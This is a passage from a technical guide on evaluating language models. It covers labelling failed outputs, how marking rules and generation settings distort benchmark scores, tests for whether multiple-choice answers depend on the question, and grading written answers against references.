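| Truncated | The output ended before the model gave an answer | A newline stop cut off Qwen3.6 during its reasoning |
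| Unparseable | The output ended normally, but the extraction rule found no answer | A model put its answer in a sentence when the rule expected a bare letter |
| Refused | The output declines to answer | Llama2-7b-Chat refused every moral scenarios question in MMLU |
| Run-on | The output answers the question and then continues with other material | Primus-Merged gave a correct severity rating, then described a course unit |
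| Off-topic | The output never addresses the question | The base version of Gemma-3-12B responded to a request for advice with marking criteria |

If a model answers in ten tokens and then rambles until it reaches the limit, the output belongs under "run-on", because the answer was complete. An output can be "unparseable" because of the extraction rule as well as the model, so a person should read these outputs and relabel them where another label fits. Refusals should also be checked, because a hosting company's content filter can block a request that the model would have answered. The auditors switched off such filters for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

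The SecEval case shows why failed requests need their own label. All 2,189 requests to GPT-5.4 failed, and the scoring program searched the error messages for the letters A to D. It found a few accidental matches and gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

The share of outputs with a readable answer should be reported beside the accuracy figure. *PLURAMATH* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 27 reasoning models on mathematics problems in 22 languages. Each prompt included an instruction to put the final answer in a box. On the four widely used languages in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the box in only about a quarter of its outputs, and its weighted accuracy was 6.3%. GPT-5.4 always used the box and scored 16.2%. Without the figures for box use, a reader might attribute the whole gap in accuracy to mathematical ability.

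Hämmerl and colleagues also had people read a sample of outputs from selected models to look for correct answers that the extraction rule had missed and for reasoning that never finished. Models often reached the limit of about 2,000 tokens before they finished. Marking an unfinished response wrong doesn't show that the model would have reached a wrong answer.

#### Keeping failures in the total

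Labelled failures have to stay in the total, or the score can become meaningless. One task in CTI-Bench gives the model a description of a software vulnerability and asks for its type, as a code from a standard catalogue. Gemma-4 produced only two readable codes for 1,000 questions, and both were correct. Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $v$ the number of readable ones and $n$ the number of questions:

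$$\frac{c}{v} = \frac{2}{2} = 100\% \qquad\qquad \frac{c}{n} = \frac{2}{1000} = 0.2\%$$

The released scoring rule used $c/v$ and reported 100%, which is 500 times the share of questions that Gemma-4 answered correctly. The two figures differ by the share of readable answers:

$$\frac{c}{n} = \frac{v}{n} \times \frac{c}{v}$$

Reporting $v/n$ with either score therefore lets a reader work out the other. The same fault gave Primus-Nemotron 100% on a task in another benchmark, SECURE, where it had answered 9.4% of the questions correctly.

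The lower figure still doesn't measure Gemma-4's knowledge. Of its other outputs, 945 contained text but no code, and the remaining 53 were apparently empty. When the auditors reran the task with standardized settings and marking, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

### Rescoring before generating anything new

With the outputs saved, an evaluator can apply a different extraction or marking rule to the same text. Rescoring takes little effort, and any change in the score must come from the rule. Generating new outputs would change the text as well, so it makes sense to rescore first.

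RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, has several marking rules, none of them specified as the official one. Exact match requires the whole output to equal the answer key, while prefix match requires only the beginning to match. On the same saved outputs, Primus-Merged scored 0.3% by exact match and 80.0% by prefix match, because it often gave the right letter and then added prose. Llama-3.3 scored 61.3% by exact match and 85.8% by prefix match. GPT-5.4 scored 90.7% under both rules.

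Rescoring can also show that a rule takes the answer from the wrong part of the output. SECURE has no released extractor, so the auditors reconstructed one that took the first option letter it found. Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options before discussing them, so the rule recorded A. It would have marked such an output as correct whenever the correct answer was A, regardless of the discussion that followed. On one SECURE task, 950 of the model's 1,072 outputs were explanations or repeated lists.

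#### When the answer isn't in the text

Some outputs contain nothing to rescore. CyberMetric's prompt ended with the instruction "Always return in this format: 'ANSWER: X'", where X stood for the chosen letter. Four models handled it badly:

| Model | Most common fault | Outputs affected, of 500 | Original score | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec | Empty output | 490 | 1.0% | 85.2% |
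| Gemma-4 | Repeated the placeholder | 404 | 4.0% | 95.2% |
| Primus-Nemotron | Empty output | 401 | 19.2% | 93.4% |
| Primus-Merged | Continued the instructions | 343 | 17.2% | 86.0% |

In one case, Primus-Merged began its reply with "(where X is the letter of the correct answer)" and then added its own formatting rules. It answered many of the same questions when the software sampled its output, and most of them after the auditors removed the placeholder and applied their standard settings. The model evidently could answer, but the prompt made more instructions a likely continuation. A reader who saw only the first reply could easily conclude that the model had lost track of the question.

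Stop sequences can also end the output before the model gives an answer. Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% on RedSage-Bench with the newline stop described earlier and 85.9% after the repair. One worked example in the audit presents the newline as the only difference between the two runs, but the audit's record of settings shows that the auditors also raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048 and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer. The newline stop explains the empty outputs, but removing it alone might not have been enough, because 100 tokens may be too few for the model to finish reasoning.

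Rescoring alone would not have repaired most of these benchmarks. The auditors found that new generation settings changed the models' ranking more than new marking rules did on five of the eight benchmarks.

#### Ranked options and written answers

Evaluators can also rank RedSage-Bench's options by log probability. The method that produced the higher score differed between Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6. The last column below averages the audit's five task scores under its standardized settings.

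| Model | Options ranked by log probability | Written answers, original prompt and text matching | Written answers, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.3 | 84.8% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.7% | 25.5% | 84.7% |

The middle column already excludes the newline fault, so that fault doesn't explain Gemma-4's 40.9-point gap. Gemma-4's standardized written score is almost the same as its ranked score, so the gap came mainly from the settings and the marking, not from an inability to write answers it can recognize. The auditors changed several things at once, so their results don't show which one mattered most. For Qwen3.6, the ranked score is the doubtful one, perhaps because ranking options at the first token gives a reasoning model no chance to reason.

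Two methods can agree and still both underestimate what a model knows. Both original scores for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and their agreement might have persuaded an evaluator that the model knew very little. With standardized settings, it answered about 85% of the questions correctly.

### Why text runs on after a correct answer

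The quickest way to tell whether the model ran on after answering or lost the question is to cut each saved output just after its first complete answer and grade the part before the cut. If that part answers the question, the model kept to the question until then, and the problem is that it didn't stop there. If the output never addresses the question, the evaluator has to change the suspect setting and generate again.

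*Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* has a content track as well as the stopping track. In the content track, the prompt states the answer's length and the model cannot choose an end marker, so bad stopping can't lower the score. In a control task, the model only has to copy a supplied answer one character at a time. A model that can't copy through this interface may fail the real task for reasons unrelated to the question.

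#### No end-of-text token

Some models have not learned to stop generating text. Li and colleagues traced one such case to training code that never rewarded the model for predicting an end-of-text token.

When a model keeps writing after a correct answer, the probability of the end-of-text token immediately after that answer can help explain why. If the probability is tiny even for "What is 2 + 2?", the model probably hasn't learned to stop. If it is high and the text continues anyway, the software may be ignoring the token or checking for a different one. Neither result suggests that the model lost track of the question.

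Further training can make a model worse at stopping without making its answers worse. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) reports an example from Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. After further training, the model's exact-match score on a Python coding test fell from 12.1% to 7.9% in a representative run. The paper attributes the entire fall to extra tokens that the model wrote after correct code. Exact match counts such outputs as failures, so someone who saw only the score might think the model had got worse at programming.

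#### The wrong chat template

Model families use different markers to end a message. If the software uses the wrong ones, a chat model may finish its answer and then write the user's next message. To check this, an evaluator can print the prompt exactly as the model received it and compare it with the developer's template. The evaluator can then correct the template and rerun the same questions with every other setting unchanged. If the stray text disappears, the template caused it, but a model that still ignores the question does so for some other reason.

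The auditors did not estimate the size of this effect. They switched several benchmarks to each model's own template but did not measure the effect of that change separately.

#### Worked examples in the prompt

A few-shot prompt contains several worked examples before the real question. Given three questions with answers, a base model may follow its own answer with a new question.

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, used this tendency deliberately. They gave base models three examples in which a new list on another subject immediately followed a completed list. Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 then often finished a list and changed the subject. This was a good result in that experiment, because the alternative was to invent more entries, but it would look like drift in an ordinary test.

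If the model stops adding extra questions when given the same questions without the examples, it was copying the examples' pattern. A stop sequence such as "Question:" can cut off the extra questions, but only if that string never appears before the answer.

#### Too large a token limit

A large token limit leaves room for rambling but doesn't cause it. *Babbling Suppression* (2026) tested code-writing models with a limit of 1,000 tokens, although the reference solutions typically needed 100 to 200. For Python, the models had completed a correct solution by about the 100th token on average, and most then kept writing. This tendency varied with the programming language.

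With greedy decoding, a shorter token limit would produce the same output cut off earlier, so the evaluator can test different limits on the saved text. Scoring the outputs cut at 200, 400 and 600 tokens shows where the answers end. If the score stays the same, the later text didn't affect it, but if a shorter cut lowers the score, some answers came late and the model needs the extra tokens. When an output doesn't address the question, this is usually clear from the early tokens too, so a shorter limit won't turn it into an answer.

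#### Degeneration under uncertainty

Models can also start repeating themselves when they have no more correct answers to give. Ivgi and colleagues wrote 95 questions with at most 15 correct answers each, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, and prompted models to list 25. Pythia-12B almost always gave correct answers first, then false ones, and finally repeated itself. Larger models in the same family gave more false answers and fewer repeated ones. The pattern also appeared when the prompt didn't ask for a particular number, so asking for too many answers was not the only cause.

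They measured repetition with a diversity score, the number of different tokens in the text divided by its length $n$:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{v \in V} \mathbb{1}[v \in x]$$

$V$ is the model's vocabulary, and the indicator is 1 if the token $v$ appears in the text $x$. A 100-token output that repeats the same four tokens scores 0.04. Wikipedia texts of up to 512 tokens typically scored between 0.7 and 0.8, while weaker models' biographies fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. Longer texts reuse more words, so comparisons should use texts of equal length.

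To test whether uncertainty is causing the repetition, the evaluator can keep the settings fixed and compare familiar subjects with obscure ones. If repetition appears mainly on the obscure ones, lack of knowledge is the likely cause. The evaluator can also check what the model repeats. If it keeps restating facts about the right actor, it still has access to the question, but if it drifts to an unrelated subject on easy items, it may not.

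Sampling at a higher temperature is a poor remedy for repetition. In these experiments on Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3, it reduced repetition but produced more false answers, which are harder to spot. Newer models may behave differently.

Repetition doesn't prove that a model is uncertain, either. On the vulnerability task where Gemma-4 produced only two readable codes, one of its outputs was the number 262594 over and over, yet it answered most of that task correctly under the standardized settings.

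### When lenient marking hides bad text

The audit covers only one subject, so it doesn't show whether the same faults are as common elsewhere. Token limits, stop sequences and marking rules work the same way in other fields, so similar faults seem likely, but the sizes of their effects may differ. The audit also used one saved run for each configuration, with no estimate of how much the results vary between runs.

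The more lenient rules can find answers that stricter rules miss, but they don't penalize unrelated text. In the severity-rating example, Primus-Merged gave the correct rating and then filled the rest of a 32-line response with unrelated text about a course unit. A rule that reads only the last line misses the correct rating, while a rule that accepts a rating anywhere in the text gives full credit. A user would notice both the rating and the unrelated text. The two rules disagreed on 96.5% of the 513 questions where at least one of them found a rating from this model.

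A scoring rule that accepts any mention of the correct answer can credit a response that doesn't settle on it. When the auditors asked Llama-3.3 for a vulnerability type, its response began with the correct code, then gave arguments for one alternative after another without settling on any. Such a rule would have marked this response as right, but the auditors' judge recorded that the model had given no answer.

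How strictly to mark an answer depends on the purpose of the test. None of the eight benchmarks set out to test formatting, so the auditors had good reason to accept a correct answer in an unexpected form. But if another program will read the output, a letter followed by three paragraphs may be useless, and exact match is closer to the right test. Evaluators can cover both cases by marking the answer leniently, recording run-on text separately, and giving relevance its own score.

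The audit's standardized outputs are unsuitable for that second mark. To prevent empty replies, the auditors made every locally run model produce at least 50 tokens, so a model that would have written "B" and stopped had to keep going. Measuring how well a model stops would require new outputs without the minimum.

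## Testing whether the correct choice depends on the question

A model can pick the right option without using the question. Suppose the options are 2, 4, 6 and 1.5, and the model picks 1.5 because it is the only one that isn't a whole number. If 1.5 is correct, the model gets the mark without showing that it can answer the question.

A model can choose the correct option for the wrong reasons. It may use cues in the options, recognise a sentence pattern that usually goes with a certain answer, follow an association common in its training data, favour one position in the list, or remember the question from training. Researchers call the general problem shortcut learning. The idea is older than chat models and also applies to image classifiers, which can learn to rely on an object's background.

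An evaluator can test whether the choice depends on the question by changing one part of the prompt and observing how the model responds.

| Change to the prompt | What a model that uses the question should do |
|---|---|
| Remove the question | Score about as well as guessing |
| Put a different question above the same options | Change its choice to fit the new question |
| Shuffle the options | Choose the same text under its new letter |
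| Replace the instruction with a misleading one | Do the task that the new instruction describes |
| Remove a needed premise | Point out that the question has no single answer |
| Add an irrelevant passage | Give the same answer as before |

A model can fail most of these tests and still have used the original question, so a bad result needs some interpretation.

### Removing the question

In a choices-only test, the model sees the options but not the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran this test on four open models, including Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, with options from ARC, MMLU and the common-sense test HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline, which is the score for always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where Llama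 2 scored 58.5%, 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed which answers were correct.

The paper examined whether the models were exploiting artifacts, which are accidental patterns in the options, or inferring the missing question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example in which the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to dispose of, and pick the can for that reason. The second method uses much of the knowledge that the question was meant to test.

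The 2024 study tested for memorised answers by giving the models the question with four copies of the correct option, blank options or no options, and asking for the letter. Only a model that remembered the item could do well, and the models beat the baseline only once, and by little. The study then had the models judge each option separately. In several cases they were less accurate than when they saw all the options together, so they were probably comparing options as well as favouring certain words.

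Finally, Balepur and colleagues had the models write the missing question and then answer it. The researchers read 50 cases in which Llama 2 chose the correct option on ARC this way. In 43 of them, the options contained an answer to the question it had written. Of those questions, 42% had the same meaning as the original, though none had the same wording. The models could evidently infer some questions, but the researchers conclude that this can't explain all of the models' accuracy when given only the choices.

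Newer models also do well without the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested twelve models this way in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC. They also read 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models. Some of it relied on shallow cues, but more often the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or guessed the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model chose correctly and 9% of the time when it chose wrongly.

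A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its choice, although this reasoning passed three standard checks. In one case the researchers tested a suspected cue directly. The question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine from the options alone because the others belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model no longer answered correctly without seeing the question.

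*BenchMarker* applies this distinction to individual items. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if strong models choose correctly from the options alone and the question they infer differs in meaning from the real one. GPT-5's comparisons of the two questions agreed with human labels on 82% of the validation items. The tool found shortcuts in 21% of the items in one audited benchmark.

When a model reconstructs a question from its answer options alone, it may be remembering the question rather than inferring it. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) treat reconstruction as an indirect sign of memorisation. They showed fourteen models only the options from 2,576 medical exam questions, and the strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. They acknowledge that a model might infer a question from distinctive options, and that failing to reconstruct one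 doesn't prove the model never saw it. Outsiders can't tell whether a model saw a question without access to its training data. But the strongest models' accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, which suggests that memory wasn't the main source of their scores.

### Swapping in another question

The simplest swap replaces the question with a random one and keeps the original options. *Artifacts or Abduction* included this test, and in 11 of 12 cases the models were less accurate with a random question than with one they had inferred themselves, so they were using the question they saw, at least to some extent. But usually none of the options answers the random question, so a model may keep its old choice only because no other option is better.

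A better swap uses a question that makes a different one of the same options correct. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built 820 such questions from six common-sense benchmarks. They paired two questions when the correct answer to each was close in meaning to a wrong option for the other. For example, both questions in a pair might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with "the sun" correct for the first question and "the rain" for the second. A model that ignored the question would choose the same option both times and score exactly 50%.

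The researchers tested twelve models and compared their ranking on these questions with their ranking on the original benchmarks. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order. They conclude that none of the models owed its high rank mainly to cues in the options. This is a reasonable conclusion about ranks, but the rankings would also match if all twelve models relied on cues equally. Counting the pairs in which a model gets both questions right would be a more direct test, because a model that ignored the question would score zero.

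### Shuffling the options

Shuffling the answer options tests whether a model prefers one position. If an evaluator asks a four-option question four times and moves the correct answer to a different letter each time, a model that always picks C will be right once. The test also detects a model that copies its letter from a sample answer in the prompt, as Llama2-70b-Chat seemed to do.

However, a model can pass this test without using the question. In the example at the start of this section, 1.5 is the odd one out wherever it appears in the list, so a model relying on that cue would choose it every time. Shuffling is still useful in a choices-only test because it helps distinguish reliance on cues from lucky guessing. A model that guesses independently each time has a 1 in 256 chance of being right in all four orders.

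### What a choices-only score of 45% means

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Given only the answer options, it gets 45 right, and guessing would get 25. We can't conclude from this that 45% of its answers were right for the wrong reasons.

Some of the 45 are lucky guesses. If the model can find the answer from the options on a share $k$ of the items and guesses on the rest, then

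$$0.45 = k + 0.25(1 - k), \qquad k = \frac{0.20}{0.75} \approx 0.27$$

So the model works out about 27 answers from the options and guesses another 18 correctly. It may have reached some of the 27 by inferring the question. Even where it used a shallow cue when the question was missing, it may well use the question when it has one, which is why Balepur and Rudinger warn against subtracting one score from the other.

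The subtraction gives 80 − 45 = 35, which is only the smallest possible number of items that the model got right with the question and wrong without it. The two sets of correct answers could share anywhere from 25 to 45 items, so the true number is between 35 and 55. To find it, the evaluator has to compare the results item by item. They might look like this:

| | Right without the question | Wrong without the question | Total |
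|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the question | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong with the question | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The items to investigate are the 40 in the first cell. For each one, the evaluator can write a second question with the same options but a different correct answer. Suppose the model switches to the new correct answer on 34, keeps its old choice on 4 and picks another wrong option on 2. Only the 4 unchanged choices, 5% of the model's 80 correct answers, suggest that the model chose from the options alone.

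Even those 4 need checking, because the model may have kept its old choice when it didn't know the answer to the new question. The evaluator can ask the new question with different options, or with none, to see whether the model knows the answer. Dropping the options from the whole test and matching written answers to a reference would avoid cues in the options, but it would no longer test why the model made its original choice.

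### Replacing the instruction

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested whether models needed a sensible instruction. Each item had two sentences, and the model had to decide whether the first implied the second. Some prompts asked this directly. Others asked whether the second sentence paraphrased the first, or whether the text was sports news. Still others put an unrelated sentence about boiling bonito flakes between the two sentences. The software compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

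After a few labelled examples, the models did as well with irrelevant instructions as with proper ones, and most also did as well with at least one kind of misleading instruction. This held for models from 235 million parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. One misleading instruction asked whether two sentences were paraphrases, when the correct answer depended on whether the first implied the second. A model that followed this instruction should have done badly, because in a sample of 30 training examples, the first sentence implied the second in 17, but only one pair was a paraphrase.

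The labelled examples may explain much of this, since a model can learn the task from them and ignore the instruction. But in a test without examples, the 3-billion-parameter version of T0, an early instruction-tuned model, did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. The exception was T0++, which was trained on more datasets than the other versions. Without examples, its accuracy differed significantly between the kinds of instruction, although it still did surprisingly well with some of the misleading ones.

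These models are now several generations old, and the result for T0++ suggests that more instruction training helps. The test also supports a narrower conclusion than its results might suggest, because both sentences were still in the prompt and a model's choice could depend on their content even if the instruction had no effect. Because the scorer accepted only "yes" or "no", a model also could not answer that the sentences were unrelated to sports.

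### Keeping the grammar and changing the meaning

A model may also rely on a sentence's grammatical pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Northeastern University and Meta trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on facts such as which country a city is in. Each type of fact always appeared in the same grammatical pattern. They then changed the words but kept the pattern, or changed the pattern but kept the meaning. The examples below are simpler than the sentences they used, and the figures are the share of correct answers from the instruction-tuned models.

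| Test sentence | Example | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Where is Paris located? | 93% | 92% | 94% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Random words, same grammar | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| Same meaning, new grammar | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 53% | 75% | 84% |
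| Pattern from another type of fact | (a city in a pattern used for genres) | 42% | 51% | 40% |

The antonyms barely reduced accuracy, even though they changed the meaning. But accuracy fell by about half when the same pair, Paris and France, appeared in another pattern, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised that the two go together.

Adam Zewe reports in MIT News that the models often gave the usual answer when the question was complete nonsense. The table supports this much more for the antonyms than for the random words, where the models gave the usual answer, such as "France", at most 24% of the time.

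Shaib and colleagues built the training data to create the association, so the experiment shows that models can learn it but doesn't measure how common it is. They also looked for it in models that others had trained. When they replaced the instruction's words with synonyms in a test of whether messages were positive or negative, GPT-4o scored 69% with familiar patterns and 36% with unfamiliar ones. They call their GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether its training included the relevant data. They didn't test reasoning models.

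### Removing a needed premise

If a question asks how far a runner travels in a week and doesn't give the length of each run, no single answer follows. A model that answers anyway must have got the missing fact from somewhere else. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such a question formally. Let $P$ be the premises, $Q$ the question and $\mathcal{F}(P, Q)$ the set of answers that logically follow. Removing premise $P_i$ creates a missing-premise question if

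$$|\mathcal{F}(P, Q)| = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad |\mathcal{F}(P \setminus \{P_i\}, Q)| \neq 1$$

To make unanswerable questions, researchers wrote formulas with undefined variables, attached the wrong question to a story problem, and deleted a necessary fact from problems in the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH. They then measured how often each model pointed out the flaw and declined to answer or asked for more information.

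| Model | Undefined formula | Wrong question | Fact missing, GSM8K | Fact missing, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 96.3% | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 78.0% | 99.0% | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 76.0% | 93.0% | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6.0% | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% |

The models usually declined to answer when a story and its question didn't match, but often answered when a single number was missing. On the intact GSM8K problems, each of the four models declined less than 2% of the time, so the higher rates on the altered problems don't come from a general tendency to decline. These are older models, and current ones may do better.

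A model can notice that information is missing without objecting. The reasoning models often noticed the gap early, then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. DeepSeek R1 wrote an average of 3,246 tokens on the incomplete GSM8K problems, compared with 1,226 on the intact ones. A model might also make a sensible assumption and answer on that basis. In a multiple-choice test, it is more telling if a model still picks the original correct option after the fact that determines it has been removed, because that choice must depend on the remaining text, the options or memory.

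### Adding an irrelevant passage

Adding an irrelevant passage to a problem shouldn't change the answer. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested this with 60 graduate microeconomics problems and 38 models. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options. Each problem had two versions, one of which included an unneeded passage that looked relevant and was typically 37 words long. The prompts either asked for an explanation or didn't, and each model answered every version five times.

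| | Without the passage | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| No explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% |

Asking for an explanation improved accuracy but did not detectably reduce the harm from the passage. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the passage, and the largest loss was 27.3 points. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 for models with no reasoning mode, but this difference was too uncertain to show that reasoning helped. The written reasoning usually still led to the stated answer, so a reader couldn't easily spot errors from the form of the response.

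The problems are private, so the models probably hadn't seen them before. A second judge model agreed with the first on 97.6% of a sample of grades. But the experiment had no version with neutral text of the same length, so some of the loss could come from the longer prompt. The test shows that the models' answers often depended on text that should have made no difference. It doesn't show that their original correct answers were right for the wrong reasons, because a model may solve a problem properly and still go wrong when something distracts it.

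### Testing against strong associations

All of these tests change an existing question. An evaluator can also write new questions in which a familiar association points to the wrong answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this in two ways in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

The first set has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a biography that fits both scientists, then adds one fact that rules one of them out. When the prompt gave only the two names as options, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. The models often answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly but still chose the wrong scientist, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain all the errors.

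The second set has 500 everyday choices. In a similar, invented example, someone wants to have a car washed at a garage 200 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. People usually walk such a short distance, but the correct choice is to drive because the car has to be at the garage. Among the four model families tested, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

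The paper explains such errors with a model in which a prompt $z$ activates several cues $k$, each associated with a task $t$. The probability of an answer $y$ is then

$$P(y \mid z) = \sum_{k,t} P(k,t \mid z)\, P(y \mid z; k,t)$$

In the car-wash example, suppose the short distance has a weight of 0.7 and always leads to "walk", and the need for the car has a weight of 0.3 and always leads to "drive". The model then answers "walk" 70% of the time, even though it has the information it needs.

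The formula describes the errors well enough, but the theory assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't affect the relative weights of the two competing cues. If that were strictly true, the fact that rules out one scientist wouldn't affect which one the model favours. An error rate of 2.5% would then be unlikely unless the correct scientist was nearly always the more familiar one. The better models seem to use the decisive fact most of the time, and the errors are more useful for finding the questions on which an association overrides it.

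## Scoring the written answer separately from accuracy

Once an evaluator knows that a model's choices depend on the question, the next step is to score what the model wrote. A single right-or-wrong mark loses too much information, because it would treat "Sydney", a refusal and a recipe for soup as equally wrong answers to the question about Australia's capital.

### Five questions for each output

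A labeller can recover most of the lost information by asking five questions in a fixed order.

| Question | Possible labels | A borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text answer at all? | Answer, refusal, empty | "Probably Canberra, but I'm not certain" is an answer |
| Does it address the question? | Yes, wrong kind of answer, unrelated | A person's name is the wrong kind of answer to "In which year?" |
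| Which answer does it give? | One of the options, something else, none | "The city where the federal parliament sits" means Canberra |
| Does it contradict itself? | Yes, no | "Sydney. No, sorry, Canberra" is a correction, not a contradiction |
| Does it stop? | Stops, runs on | A closing offer of further help still counts as stopping |

Labelling in this order prevents double counting. An empty output needs no further labels, and unrelated text has no answer to record. If the text gives two incompatible answers without a final choice, the labeller should record both but give no credit. If it pairs the wrong letter with the right words, as in "A. Canberra", the labeller can record the words as the answer and the letter as a contradiction.

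The labeller records which answer the text gives but doesn't judge whether it is right, because a program can compare it with the answer key later. Outputs that the software cut off need to be rerun before anyone labels them. The reasoning needs a separate check for soundness.

### Labelling blind to the recorded choice

The labeller shouldn't know which option first-token scoring recorded. Suppose the output is "Sydney is the biggest city, although parliament sits in Canberra." A labeller who knows the scorer recorded Canberra will probably label this as Canberra, and one who knows it recorded Sydney may label it as Sydney. In both cases the label matches the recorded option, so the measured mismatch rate will be too low.

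To avoid this, the evaluator can give each output a random number, mix the outputs of all the models, and show the labeller only the question, the options and the full text. The model's name and the answer key should stay hidden. Two people should label the same sample independently, and the evaluator should add the recorded choices only after they have finished. If the text begins with "B", the labeller will still see that choice, as a user would.

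Questions without answer options are harder to label blind, because a labeller may need to see the reference answer to decide whether a free answer means the same thing. For these questions, it's best to finish the relevance labels first and compare the answers with the reference afterwards.

### Matching the answer to a reference

In answer matching, a model answers the question without seeing any options, and a second model decides whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. The method worked well on mathematics problems, where Chandak and colleagues could check the grades with software. They needed people to check the grades on questions with answers in ordinary language.

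Two of the researchers independently graded answers from four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3. They graded 800 answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 792 from GPQA-Diamond, a small set of very difficult science questions. They accepted numerical answers within 1% of the reference. They accepted answers that were more or less specific than the reference only if they included everything in it. They then kept the questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without answer options and that had only one correct answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

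Their measure of agreement, here and on the mathematics problems, was Scott's $\pi$:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree, $p$ and $q$ are the shares that each grader marks correct, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Raw agreement can overstate how good a grader is. If a model is right 70% of the time, a grader that marks every answer correct will agree with the true grades 70% of the time. In this case $p = 0.7$ and $q = 1$, so $P_e$ is 0.745 and $\pi$ is −0.18, slightly worse than chance.

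On both sets, recent models used as matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B, a small model, came close. Judge models without the reference agreed less with the human grades, and multiple-choice scores agreed least. Among the strongest of these judges, over 80% of errors came from accepting wrong answers.

A mathematics result shows why overall accuracy is a poor test of a grading method. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B each option separately and credited it only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. Its accuracy under this method was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often credited different questions. Agreement with the true grades was only 0.43 for this method, compared with at least 0.97 for matching.

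#### Effects on rankings

The ranking of models also changed when Chandak and colleagues scored 17 of them on written answers instead of multiple choice. Several small commercial chat models rose, including GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some open models fell sharply, such as Gemma-3 27B on MMLU-Pro and Llama-4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by over 20% across the models, and the best model scored 60%.

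Newer models have since replaced these, so their order is of little use now. But the changes in rank didn't depend much on the choice of matcher. The rankings from three different matchers did not differ significantly.

Matching cost no more to run than multiple choice in these tests. The models wrote longer responses when given options, often because they solved the problem first and then, if their answer wasn't among the options, tried again or went through them one by one. Running the matcher cost little by comparison.

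#### What matching leaves out

Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. Removing such questions cut the datasets by more than half overall and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. For a question with several correct answers, someone would have to list all of them as reference answers.

The researchers didn't test whether a vague answer or several answers at once could produce a false match. Labelling contradictions before matching would catch some of these cases, though probably not the vague ones.

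Matching also doesn't measure whether a response is relevant or stops when it should. For reasoning models, the researchers asked for the final answer inside a pair of tags and graded only the text between them. This is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but a model could write anything outside the tags without losing marks.

### Rating relevance directly

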